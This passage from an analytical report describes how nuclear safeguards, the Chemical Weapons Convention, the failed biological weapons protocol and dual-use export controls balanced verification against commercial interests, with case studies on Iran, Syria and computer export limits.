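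Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for material lost in production. It also sets a target for how quickly inspectors should detect a loss, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target time for detecting a loss |
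|---|---|---|
| Plutonium already separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

### West German industry and the limits on inspectors

West German politicians and companies attacked the draft treaty for much of 1967. Some of their complaints were about defence and national standing, but one was commercial. West Germany was starting to export reactors, and the draft would open its plants to international inspectors while the plants of its American, British and Soviet competitors stayed closed. Companies feared that inspectors, some from the Soviet bloc, would pass their designs to rivals.

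Engineers at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, led by Wolf Häfele, proposed measuring the flow of material at a few fixed points in a plant, with instruments where possible, so that inspectors would not need to move freely through it. The treaty's preamble endorses this use of instruments "at certain strategic points".

In December 1967 President Johnson responded to the complaint about competition by offering to let the IAEA inspect American civilian plants too, and Britain soon made a similar offer. The treaty required neither offer, and inspectors could learn nothing about either country's weapons programme. The offers mainly reassured West German and Japanese companies that they would not be the only ones with inspectors in their factories.

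The IAEA's board wrote further protections into the model safeguards agreement it approved in 1971. The agency must avoid unduly interfering with plant operations and must protect commercial secrets. A government may reject individual inspectors, and routine inspections normally cover only the agreed strategic points. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975.

The model agreement even caps the amount of routine inspection. For a plant that handles plutonium, the maximum is usually

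30 × √E inspector-days a year,

where E is the plant's stock or its annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant with four times as much plutonium therefore gets at most twice as much inspection.

Vaynman and Volpe offer one explanation for why governments accepted inspectors. Inspections must be intensive because civilian and military nuclear work are hard to tell apart. But nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the rest of the country's armed forces or economy. The West German dispute fits this account, since companies worried about secrets within one industry and negotiators could specify which parts of a plant to keep private.

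### Why a larger industry is harder to check

Reprocessing plants strain these limits most. They dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium, which can be used in new fuel. A large plant might separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about what the Japanese plant at Rokkasho is designed to handle. If measurements of that plutonium are uncertain by 1%, the annual accounts are uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

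The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. Suppose the 80 kg is one standard deviation of the measurement error, and inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of 20. They would then raise an alarm only when more than about 132 kg seemed to be missing. A theft would have to be about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95% chance of triggering that alarm.

More frequent accounting makes a sudden loss easier to detect. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, and a 1% error on that is less than 7 kg, so by the same reasoning inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg. But someone who took 1 kg a week would remove more than six significant quantities in a year, while each month's loss stayed within the error. Random errors partly cancel over the year, which would help reveal the theft, but the errors of an instrument that always reads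 slightly high or low add up.

The cap on inspection offers little reassurance here. For 8,000 kg of plutonium, the formula allows about 2,700 inspector-days a year, or nine full-time inspectors. Barnard and colleagues had expected to need 300 inspectors for one enrichment plant, although they had no modern instruments and assumed inspectors would have to question the staff.

If the industry grew tenfold with the same instruments, the measurement uncertainty would grow from 80 kg to as much as 800 kg, but the amount needed for a bomb would still be 8 kg. Inspectors would have to rely more on watching the plant and less on measuring what is in it. Seals and cameras can make theft difficult even where the accounts cannot rule it out, so a large uncertainty does not mean that anything has been stolen.

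The number of reactors matters less than this arithmetic suggests, because inspectors can count fuel assemblies. Reprocessing and enrichment plants are harder to inspect, but fortunately for the treaty, most countries with nuclear power have neither. Reprocessing has rarely made commercial sense, and supplier countries have been reluctant to export either technology.

### Outside the treaty and around it

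India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. It had never joined the treaty, and the reactor was not under IAEA safeguards. Supplier governments responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules.

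Iraq was a more serious embarrassment because it belonged to the treaty. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha during the 1980s and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret enrichment programme, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that the routine inspections had not covered. One of its methods separated uranium with giant electromagnets, which the United States had abandoned as inefficient after the Second World War and few people expected anyone to revive.

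Iraq did most of its nuclear weapons work with material and equipment that it never declared, so it did not need to falsify its nuclear accounts. Inspectors missed this partly because of the concessions to industry, which normally limited them to agreed points in declared plants. They could request a special inspection elsewhere, but they needed a reason to suspect a particular site, and the IAEA had not used this power to search for hidden plants.

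In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol to close this gap. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on nuclear fuel and its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, including work by private firms that hold no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can swab surfaces for traces of undeclared uranium or plutonium. Companies may cover equipment or restrict access to protect their secrets. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it remains voluntary, so the governments that most concern inspectors can decline it.

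### Iran's claim to enrich

Iran has tested the wording of Article IV more than any other country. An exiled opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA then found that Iran had violated its obligations. Sanctions and years of negotiation followed. Wasil and colleagues recount that in the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted extensive inspections and limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first, then gradually abandoned them.

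The deal had capped enrichment at 3.67%, which suits fuel for power reactors. Iran later enriched uranium to nearly 60%, for which it had very little civilian use. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the work needed to reach that level comes in the early stages, when the plant has to process a great deal of natural uranium to concentrate a small amount of uranium-235. By the standard formula for enrichment work, and assuming the plant's waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, reaching 3.67% takes about 64% of the work needed to reach 90%, and reaching 60% takes about 98%. Even a genuine fuel programme therefore shortens breakout time.

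Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging its three known working enrichment plants, but inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium. Before the strikes, the IAEA had estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That amount contains roughly ten significant quantities, the same as the measurement uncertainty in the reprocessing example.

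In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station. The agency has never inspected another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

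A second war, which began in February 2026, has not settled the legal question. In June, Iran insisted that any agreement must recognise its right to enrich and let it keep its enriched material, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*. Washington has resisted any agreement that allows Iran to enrich. In early December the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, suggested that the United States accept Iranian enrichment for civilian purposes if Iran reopens the Strait of Hormuz. He thought the treaty allowed enrichment up to 3.75%. The treaty contains no such limit, as The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens and Iran keeps* points out. Iran's mission in Vienna also denies that any binding agreement sets a ceiling, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) by Press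 TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

Iran's enrichment of uranium has little commercial value. Iran has one nuclear power station, and Russia supplies its fuel, so Iran could buy what it needs for far less than the sanctions have cost it. Its government values enrichment for other reasons, including independence from foreign suppliers, national pride and presumably the option of a weapon. A right to civilian technology can therefore be a serious obstacle to restricting it, even when the technology earns almost nothing. Article IV promised the right without naming a limit, so anyone who wanted a limit had to negotiate it separately, and Iran could treat each proposal as an attempt to take away a right it already had.

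Iran may leave the treaty. In March 2026, Iranian lawmakers introduced a bill to withdraw, and the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has said that membership failed to protect the country. If Iran left, the IAEA would lose its treaty right to inspect even the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. About 30 countries generate nuclear power. The bargain looks like a success on that record, though it isn't the only reason so few countries have the bomb. West Germany and Japan had American military protection and might not have built the bomb even without the treaty.

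Several political scientists have asked whether the treaty's support for civilian nuclear power undermined its limits on weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) assembled more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He compared countries that received help with those that did not, controlling for other influences such as military threats. Recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb. The link was stronger for countries that faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help gives a country trained people and equipment, which lowers the expected cost of a bomb and makes leaders more willing to try to build one when they feel threatened.

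In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow separated the IAEA's help with the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium processing, from its other work, which includes medicine and agriculture. They found that since 1972, countries that received fuel-cycle help have been more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This result is awkward for the treaty because Article IV promises this kind of assistance, and the agency providing it is also responsible for preventing diversion to weapons.

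Cause and effect may run the other way. A government that already wants the option of building a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help, and it would then appear in the data as a recipient that later started a weapons programme. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because governments conceal such intentions. A handful of cases can also shift the estimates considerably, because few countries have ever started a weapons programme.

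In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig instead found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive assistance, meaning weapon designs, weapons-grade material or help in building enrichment or reprocessing plants. On his account, ordinary reactor sales are much less dangerous. This is consistent with safeguards calculations, where enrichment and reprocessing are also the hard cases. It suggests that the treaty could have promised electricity and medicine while withholding a few specific technologies, with only a modest loss to civilians.

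Nicholas Miller goes further in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepts that a power programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but argues that it also attracts foreign scrutiny and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea was secretly pursuing a bomb and planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. It gave up the purchase after the United States threatened to withhold financing for its next power reactor. The reactor's civilian value helped the United States restrain South Korea, which wanted the reactor and depended on a foreign government to get it.

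## How did the Chemical Weapons Convention control weapons without closing chemical plants?

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes quantity part of its definition of a chemical weapon, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no limit on enrichment. It also covers a much larger industry than the nuclear treaty does. The convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It has 193 members, and its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

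### A weapon defined by its purpose

Article II of the Convention defines a toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the chemical's type and quantity suit the permitted purpose. This rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, also covers precursors, the ingredients for making toxic chemicals.

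The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine. A government may also hold toxic chemicals for developing protection against them, for military uses that don't depend on poisoning people, and for law enforcement, including riot control.

Phosgene shows how the rule works. It killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and manufacturers now use it to make polyurethane foam and hard plastics. The treaty lets a factory keep enough phosgene to supply its plastics line, but treats the chemical as a weapon if it is loaded into an artillery shell or stockpiled in amounts far larger than the factory could use.

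Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people, as the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains. A list of banned chemicals would have been simpler, but a government could have evaded it by using an unlisted compound. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin found in a South American frog. Chemists have made epibatidine since the 1990s in a search for new painkillers. It is on none of the treaty's lists, but using it to kill someone still makes it a chemical weapon.

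Inspectors can compare the amount of a chemical a company buys with the amount of product it makes, even though they cannot observe the company's intentions. For example, if a company buys tonnes of a precursor to make dye, inspectors can check that it has dye to sell.

By July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). They had also declared 97 weapons factories. They destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful production, so even some of the plants that had made the weapons could stay in business.

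### Which factories have to report?

The general purpose criterion covers every toxic chemical, but inspectors could not visit everyone who owns one. The treaty therefore has three lists, called schedules, which determine who must report to the OPCW and who must admit inspectors. A fourth group covers factories that make large amounts of organic chemicals (most carbon compounds) that are not on any of the lists.

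| Group | What it contains | Example | Annual amount that must be declared | Annual amount that brings routine inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons and close relatives with little or no peaceful use | Sarin | Nearly all production | Any declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Weapon ingredients with some civilian uses | Thiodiglycol | Over 1 tonne, for most | Over 10 tonnes, for most | 49 |
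| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Most other carbon compounds | Methanol | Over 200 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes | 130 |

Schedule 1 comes closest to an outright ban. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. These exceptions allow some civilian uses. Doctors treat some cancers with a nitrogen mustard, and food laboratories use the poison saxitoxin as a standard for testing shellfish. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare them.

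The Schedule 2 rules apply to companies that make, process or use the chemicals. The Schedule 3 rules apply only to producers and traders, so they do not cover the many companies that buy these chemicals as raw materials.

Factories in the last group make no listed chemicals, but some have reactors and pipes that could produce a weapon after modest changes. Their declaration threshold falls to 30 tonnes for a compound containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements. Tonnage is a crude guide to danger, however, because a small pesticide plant that changes products every few weeks may be much easier to convert than a huge methanol plant, which can make little except methanol.

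At an April 1997 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Senator Joseph Biden listed oil refineries and makers of explosives, plastics and textiles among the industries with no obligations under the convention. Breweries were also exempt because they make alcohol by a biological process. Biden estimated that the Schedule 1 rules would apply to 11 American facilities, the Schedule 2 rules to fewer than 35 and the Schedule 3 rules to about 100. As many as 1,800 companies would have to report unscheduled chemicals.

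The thresholds are in tonnes because armies have used gas by the tonne. Thresholds that high offer little protection against terrorists. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few litres of impure sarin.

### Following thiodiglycol from the factory

Thiodiglycol dissolves dyes well, so manufacturers use it in textile printing and ballpoint pen ink. One chemical step converts it into sulphur mustard, the blistering agent that Iraq used against Iran in the 1980s. Iraq bought much of its thiodiglycol from Western suppliers. One of them, the trader Frans van Anraat, sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes, and in 2005 a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes.

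A company that makes 400 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year in a treaty member country tells its government's national authority each autumn how much it expects to make in the coming year. Soon after that year ends, it reports how much it made, used, imported and exported, and what the chemical was for. The British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

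The national authority then sends a declaration to the OPCW. Ninety governments declared relevant activity for 2024, 21 of them after the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

The factory must admit inspectors because it makes more than 10 tonnes. The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice, and the visit lasts no more than 96 hours. Inspectors compare the declaration with production logs, storage tanks and sales records. They also look for signs that the factory has made mustard gas or another Schedule 1 chemical, and they may analyse samples on site.

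A textile printer that buys 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol must also declare it and accept inspectors, but one that buys half a tonne has to do neither. If the factory exports some, the exporting and importing governments both report the trade, and the OPCW compares their figures. These often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January.

The factory may not sell thiodiglycol to a buyer in a country outside the treaty. The members exempted mixtures that contain no more than 10% of it and consumer goods in retail packaging, so companies can still export pens packaged for retail sale.

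OPCW inspectors do not try to account for every few kilograms of a chemical, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium, and they could not. At a factory handling 400 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a 1% uncertainty in the records could hide the loss of 4 tonnes, enough to make about 5 tonnes of mustard gas. Finding traces of mustard gas, or the equipment to make it, is a better test than checking whether the recorded quantities add up.

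### How companies kept their secrets

Chemical companies had good reason to worry about foreign inspectors in their plants, because a company may depend on knowing which catalyst or temperature lets it make a product more cheaply than its rivals.

One protection was to collect very little information. William Reinsch of the US Commerce Department brought the draft American form for unscheduled organic chemicals to the 1997 hearing. On its three pages, a company had to give only its address, a contact and a broad range for its total output, without naming any product.

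For a plant that expected regular inspections, the government and the OPCW could negotiate a facility agreement setting out what inspectors may see. Reinsch told the senators that his department would first ask the company which rooms and procedures it wanted to keep private. Governments may also reject individual inspectors in advance. The treaty's confidentiality annex requires the OPCW to request only the information it needs and binds its staff to secrecy, even after they leave.

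The most intrusive visits are challenge inspections. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, including an undeclared site, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop it. Under a procedure called managed access, the inspected country's officials then negotiate how much the inspectors see. The officials may remove papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. They may let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of entering them all, or limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. If they refuse access to something, they must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

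Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, told the senators that these precautions would fail. In a practice inspection of a rocket-propellant factory, a team took samples outside the building and used them to work out the propellant's ingredients and much about how the factory made it, all secret. She added that a dishonest inspector could hide a sampling device in a ballpoint pen. Reinsch replied that the Defense Department had developed procedures to control what the instruments revealed.

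Bailey had a point about military secrets, but the chemical companies had run their own practice inspections and judged the risk to commercial secrets acceptable. Congress still passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate forbade inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Those exceptions weaken the treaty beyond the United States, because other governments can cite them to refuse inspectors.

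### Why chemical companies lobbied for the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, had worked with negotiators for almost 20 years. Its president, Frederick Webber, testified that the association had at first shared many of the critics' worries. It helped write the rules on inspections and record-keeping, then tested them in real factories. Its members owned most of the roughly 200 American plants that would have to both report and admit inspectors.

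Webber told the senators that companies had a duty to stop anyone turning their products into weapons. Companies also had a commercial reason to support the treaty. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, and may sell those countries Schedule 3 chemicals only with assurances about how the chemicals will be used. If the Senate refused to ratify, American exporters would face restrictions intended for countries such as North Korea. Biden said the United States had insisted on these penalties under Presidents Reagan and Bush.

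According to the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Industry strongly supports CWC*, the association estimated that staying out of the treaty could put $600 million of sales a year at risk. The association was lobbying for ratification, so its estimate is unlikely to be too low. By Webber's figures, the American industry sold more than $365 billion of chemicals a year and exported more than $60 billion, so the threatened sales were about 1% of exports and less than 0.2% of all sales. This was a small threat to the industry as a whole, but the treaty also required very little of it.

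Opponents argued that the association spoke for big companies. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that it had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, had told the committee that large firms cope well with regulation, which can keep smaller competitors out. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the association hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber was furious at that kind of accusation and cited his industry's support for strict export controls.

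The small companies at the hearing had very different stakes. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm, feared that a visitor could copy his process by seeing how he had arranged the equipment. Reinsch answered that plants like Johnson's would have no inspections for at least three years, and few after that. Wayne Spears's pipe company turned out not to be covered by the treaty. *Business backs the CWC*, a page on the Federation of American Scientists' website, reports that the National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby, denied opposing the treaty. The lobby no longer expected the treaty to affect its members.

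The Senate approved ratification by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). The treaty took effect five days later. Industry support helped it pass, as did endorsements from former presidents and serving generals. The industry's backing deprived opponents of what could have been their best argument, that the treaty would ruin a major American exporter.

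Civilian value helped the treaty because companies could keep their products and would lose customers if their country did not join. An AI halt could use similar trade penalties, but they would have to be far larger to persuade a company to give up the next version of its main product.

### Why the same approach failed for biology

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating an additional protocol to check compliance. The draft followed the chemical treaty in many ways. Governments would declare certain laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit some of them, and members could request an investigation of a suspicious site.

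Drug and biotechnology companies had more to fear from inspectors than most chemical companies did. A drug maker's most valuable secret may be a microbe it has spent years improving, and a few living cells on a swab could be enough for a rival to grow its own supply. Companies also feared that their reputations would suffer if the public heard that weapons inspectors had visited a vaccine plant. The American drug industry's trade body opposed routine visits to sites that nobody suspected. An official visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994, which the State Department handled badly, had made companies more wary.

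A government that wants to inspect plants in Russia or Iran must accept the same inspections at home, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Negotiators therefore could not exempt American companies. The treaty had to give inspectors enough access to be useful abroad without exposing trade secrets in the United States.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the 218-page draft and said that no changes could make it acceptable. The group worked by consensus, so the talks collapsed. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons.

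Mahley mainly argued that biology has no equivalent of the chemical schedules. Chemical weapon precursors are often toxic and corrosive, so making them takes recognisable equipment, and it is economical to make them in a limited number of plants. Governments can list those plants, and a plant missing from the list looks suspicious. But almost any biological facility of reasonable size could be used for some weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they opened, closed and moved too often for any list to stay accurate.

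The protocol would therefore have covered only some of the relevant sites, and inspectors would have visited only some of those. Most visits would also have gone to countries with large biotechnology industries, the countries Mahley considered least likely to cheat.

Mahley also listed risks to American interests. A plant's total capacity could reveal the size of its market, and the arrangement of its equipment could show why it was efficient. A company that hid this information might attract suspicion, and disproving a false accusation could force it to reveal more secrets. The United States also had the largest declared programme of research into defences against germ weapons, and he did not want to expose its findings. Finally, some delegations wanted to abolish export-control clubs such as the Australia Group, whose members coordinate limits on chemical and biological exports.

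### Did the drug industry kill the protocol?

On the day of the announcement, reporters asked Mahley about the drug companies. He said it was "incorrect" to blame their lobbying and that government agencies had judged the text on its merits (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

Supporters of the protocol rejected the government's reasoning too. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol: A Huge Mistake Based on Illogical Assessments* is the title of a 2001 paper by Pearson, Dando and Sims. The Federation of American Scientists argued that inspectors could deter cheating without intruding much and that safeguards for confidential information were available. It blamed the Clinton administration for giving the talks no priority and making little effort to recruit leaders of the biological industry, and did not consider the threat to business secrets the real obstacle.

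The industry may have had more influence on the protocol's text than on the final decision. Companies had pressed for managed access throughout the talks, and each concession made inspections less likely to find anything. American officials could then reject the protocol as ineffective. But Mahley said his government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even those would not produce reliable information. If he was right, the protocol would have failed even if every drug company had accepted unrestricted inspections.

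In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly tested a model germ bomb and built a small germ factory from commercial equipment, which officials described as defensive research. These projects gave the government a military reason to avoid inspectors, apart from the drug industry's wishes. The difficulty of inspecting biological work and the government's secrecy seem to explain the decision better than lobbying does.

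Drug companies could also have helped. A few years later, CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, brought together experts from the industry to design inspections that would protect trade secrets, citing the chemical industry's earlier work as the model. By then there was no negotiation in which to use their proposals.

### How much do inspectors miss?

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but warned in March that travel costs and security problems might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed the 2027 figure as a return to an earlier level.

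In the 2010s, roughly 5,000 plants were open to inspection. If the number is still about the same, inspectors visit around 4% of them a year, and an average plant would wait 25 years for a visit. Inspectors visit Schedule 2 plants, which handle the chemicals closest to weapons, far more often. The long waits are mostly at plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals.

The treaty itself keeps the number low in countries with many plants. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals combined, the most inspections a country can receive in a year is

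3 + 5% of its declared plants, up to a maximum of 20.

A country with 100 such plants can therefore receive eight inspections a year. On Biden's 1997 estimates, the United States had about 1,900. Without the ceiling, the formula would allow 98 inspections a year there, but the ceiling cuts this to 20, so the average plant would be inspected once every 95 years. The nuclear formula lets inspection grow with the square root of the plutonium in a plant, whereas the number of chemical inspections stops growing once a country has 340 plants. Beyond that point, a larger industry means a smaller chance of inspection for each plant.

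Challenge inspections should make up for this, because they can reach any plant at short notice, but no government has ever requested one. A government that accuses another and finds nothing would be embarrassed, and it may expect a demand to inspect its own plants in return. Managed access makes finding nothing more likely, because it gives a guilty country time and legal cover to hide evidence. The possibility of a challenge may still deter some cheating, but less so if everyone expects that nobody will request one.

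Permitted uses can also provide cover for prohibited ones. The convention lets police use tear gas on rioters but bans its use as a method of warfare. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) describes three reports confirming that samples Ukraine had collected along the front line contained the riot-control agent CS. Governments must declare which riot-control agents they hold but do not have to accept regular inspections of them, so the OPCW cannot verify that a government keeps them only for its police.

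### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and surrendered more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In 2014 OPCW investigators concluded that someone was using chlorine against Syrian villages. Investigators later found Syrian government forces responsible for several attacks, including one at Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people.

Chlorine is not on any of the schedules. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with it, and factories use millions of tonnes of it to make plastics. Because chlorine isn't an organic chemical, a factory that makes nothing else doesn't have to be declared. Under the general purpose criterion, the Syrian government still broke the treaty as soon as it obtained chlorine for use as a weapon.

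In the most recent finding, from January 2026, OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder on a cave system in the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The attack injured 35 people and affected dozens more. An earlier OPCW mission had identified the weapon as an industrial chlorine cylinder.

Syria had also hidden part of its older weapons programme, as inspectors confirmed after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. More than 100 locations may have been involved. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Officials of the new government said the cylinders had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed by a scrapyard.

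OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organization in 2021. Stronger penalties required action by the UN Security Council, where Russia protected its ally. In 2017, a Russian veto ended the joint UN and OPCW inquiry that had been assigning blame for the attacks.

Stricter rules for industry would probably not have prevented the chlorine attacks. Inspectors would have had to track cylinders to waterworks and factories all over the world, and a government at war could still have seized cylinders within its own country. Exempting chlorine spared civilians an enormous burden, but it left the treaty dependent on punishing a government after it had used the gas.

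## What happened when dual-use export controls met commercial markets?

Export controls apply earlier than inspections do, when a company wants to sell something abroad. If officials think the buyer may use it for weapons, they can block the sale. Each refusal costs an identifiable company money, so these controls are a good case for studying how commercial pressure affects a security rule.

### How a dual-use regime works

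Governments in an export-control regime agree on a list of goods, usually with technical thresholds, such as how precisely a machine tool can cut. Each then writes the list into its own law. A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its government for a licence, and officials consider the item, the buyer, the stated use and the chance that the buyer will resell it.

No control list is complete, so most members add a catch-all rule covering unlisted goods that the exporter knows the buyer wants for a weapons programme. An ordinary pump that needs no licence for sale to a dairy may need one for sale to a missile factory. The regime has no court or inspectorate. If a government licenses a sale that other members dislike, they will complain, but the regime cannot penalise it.

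The United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members could block one another's exports, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Cold War, because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict exports to.

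The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, sets conditions for nuclear exports. It normally requires a buyer that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state to put all its nuclear activities under safeguards. In 2008 it exempted India from this requirement at the request of the United States, which wanted India as a strategic partner. Reactor makers in several member countries also wanted Indian orders.

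The Australia Group, formed in 1985 in response to Iraq's chemical purchases, coordinates its members' export licences for chemicals, pathogens and related equipment. Before making a sale that another member has refused, a member is supposed to consult the one that refused it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and covers conventional weapons and a long list of dual-use goods, including computers. Members tell each other which licences they refuse, but they cannot block one another's sales. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that one member may sell what another has refused to. A company that loses a licence can therefore warn its government that a foreign competitor will lawfully take the order.

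### Faster computers and higher limits

In 1992 the US Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second (195 MTOPS). Such computers could forecast the weather, but also help design nuclear weapons or manage a battlefield. The government then raised the limit repeatedly. These are the main increases, and the figures from 1996 onwards apply to countries such as China and Russia.

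| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Computer makers argued that foreign companies would make any sale Washington refused. Officials mostly agreed, and added that technology was advancing too fast for a fixed limit. In January 2001 President Clinton said he would prefer to end export controls on computers altogether, but a 1997 law prevented him.

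Congress had passed that law because the 1996 change went badly. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that Commerce issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal 1995 and only 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian buyer was civilian, often without the government's intelligence. Seventeen American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

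The 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to such countries, and required officials to check on the computers after delivery. By January 2002, about 700 checks were overdue. The checks also had limited value, because an official could confirm where a computer was but not what its owner used it for.

### Had the computer controls already failed?

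Each time, officials justified the increase by saying that computers of that speed were, or soon would be, available to anyone. If they were right, the industry got what it wanted only because the controls had stopped working, and the case provides little evidence about commercial pressure.

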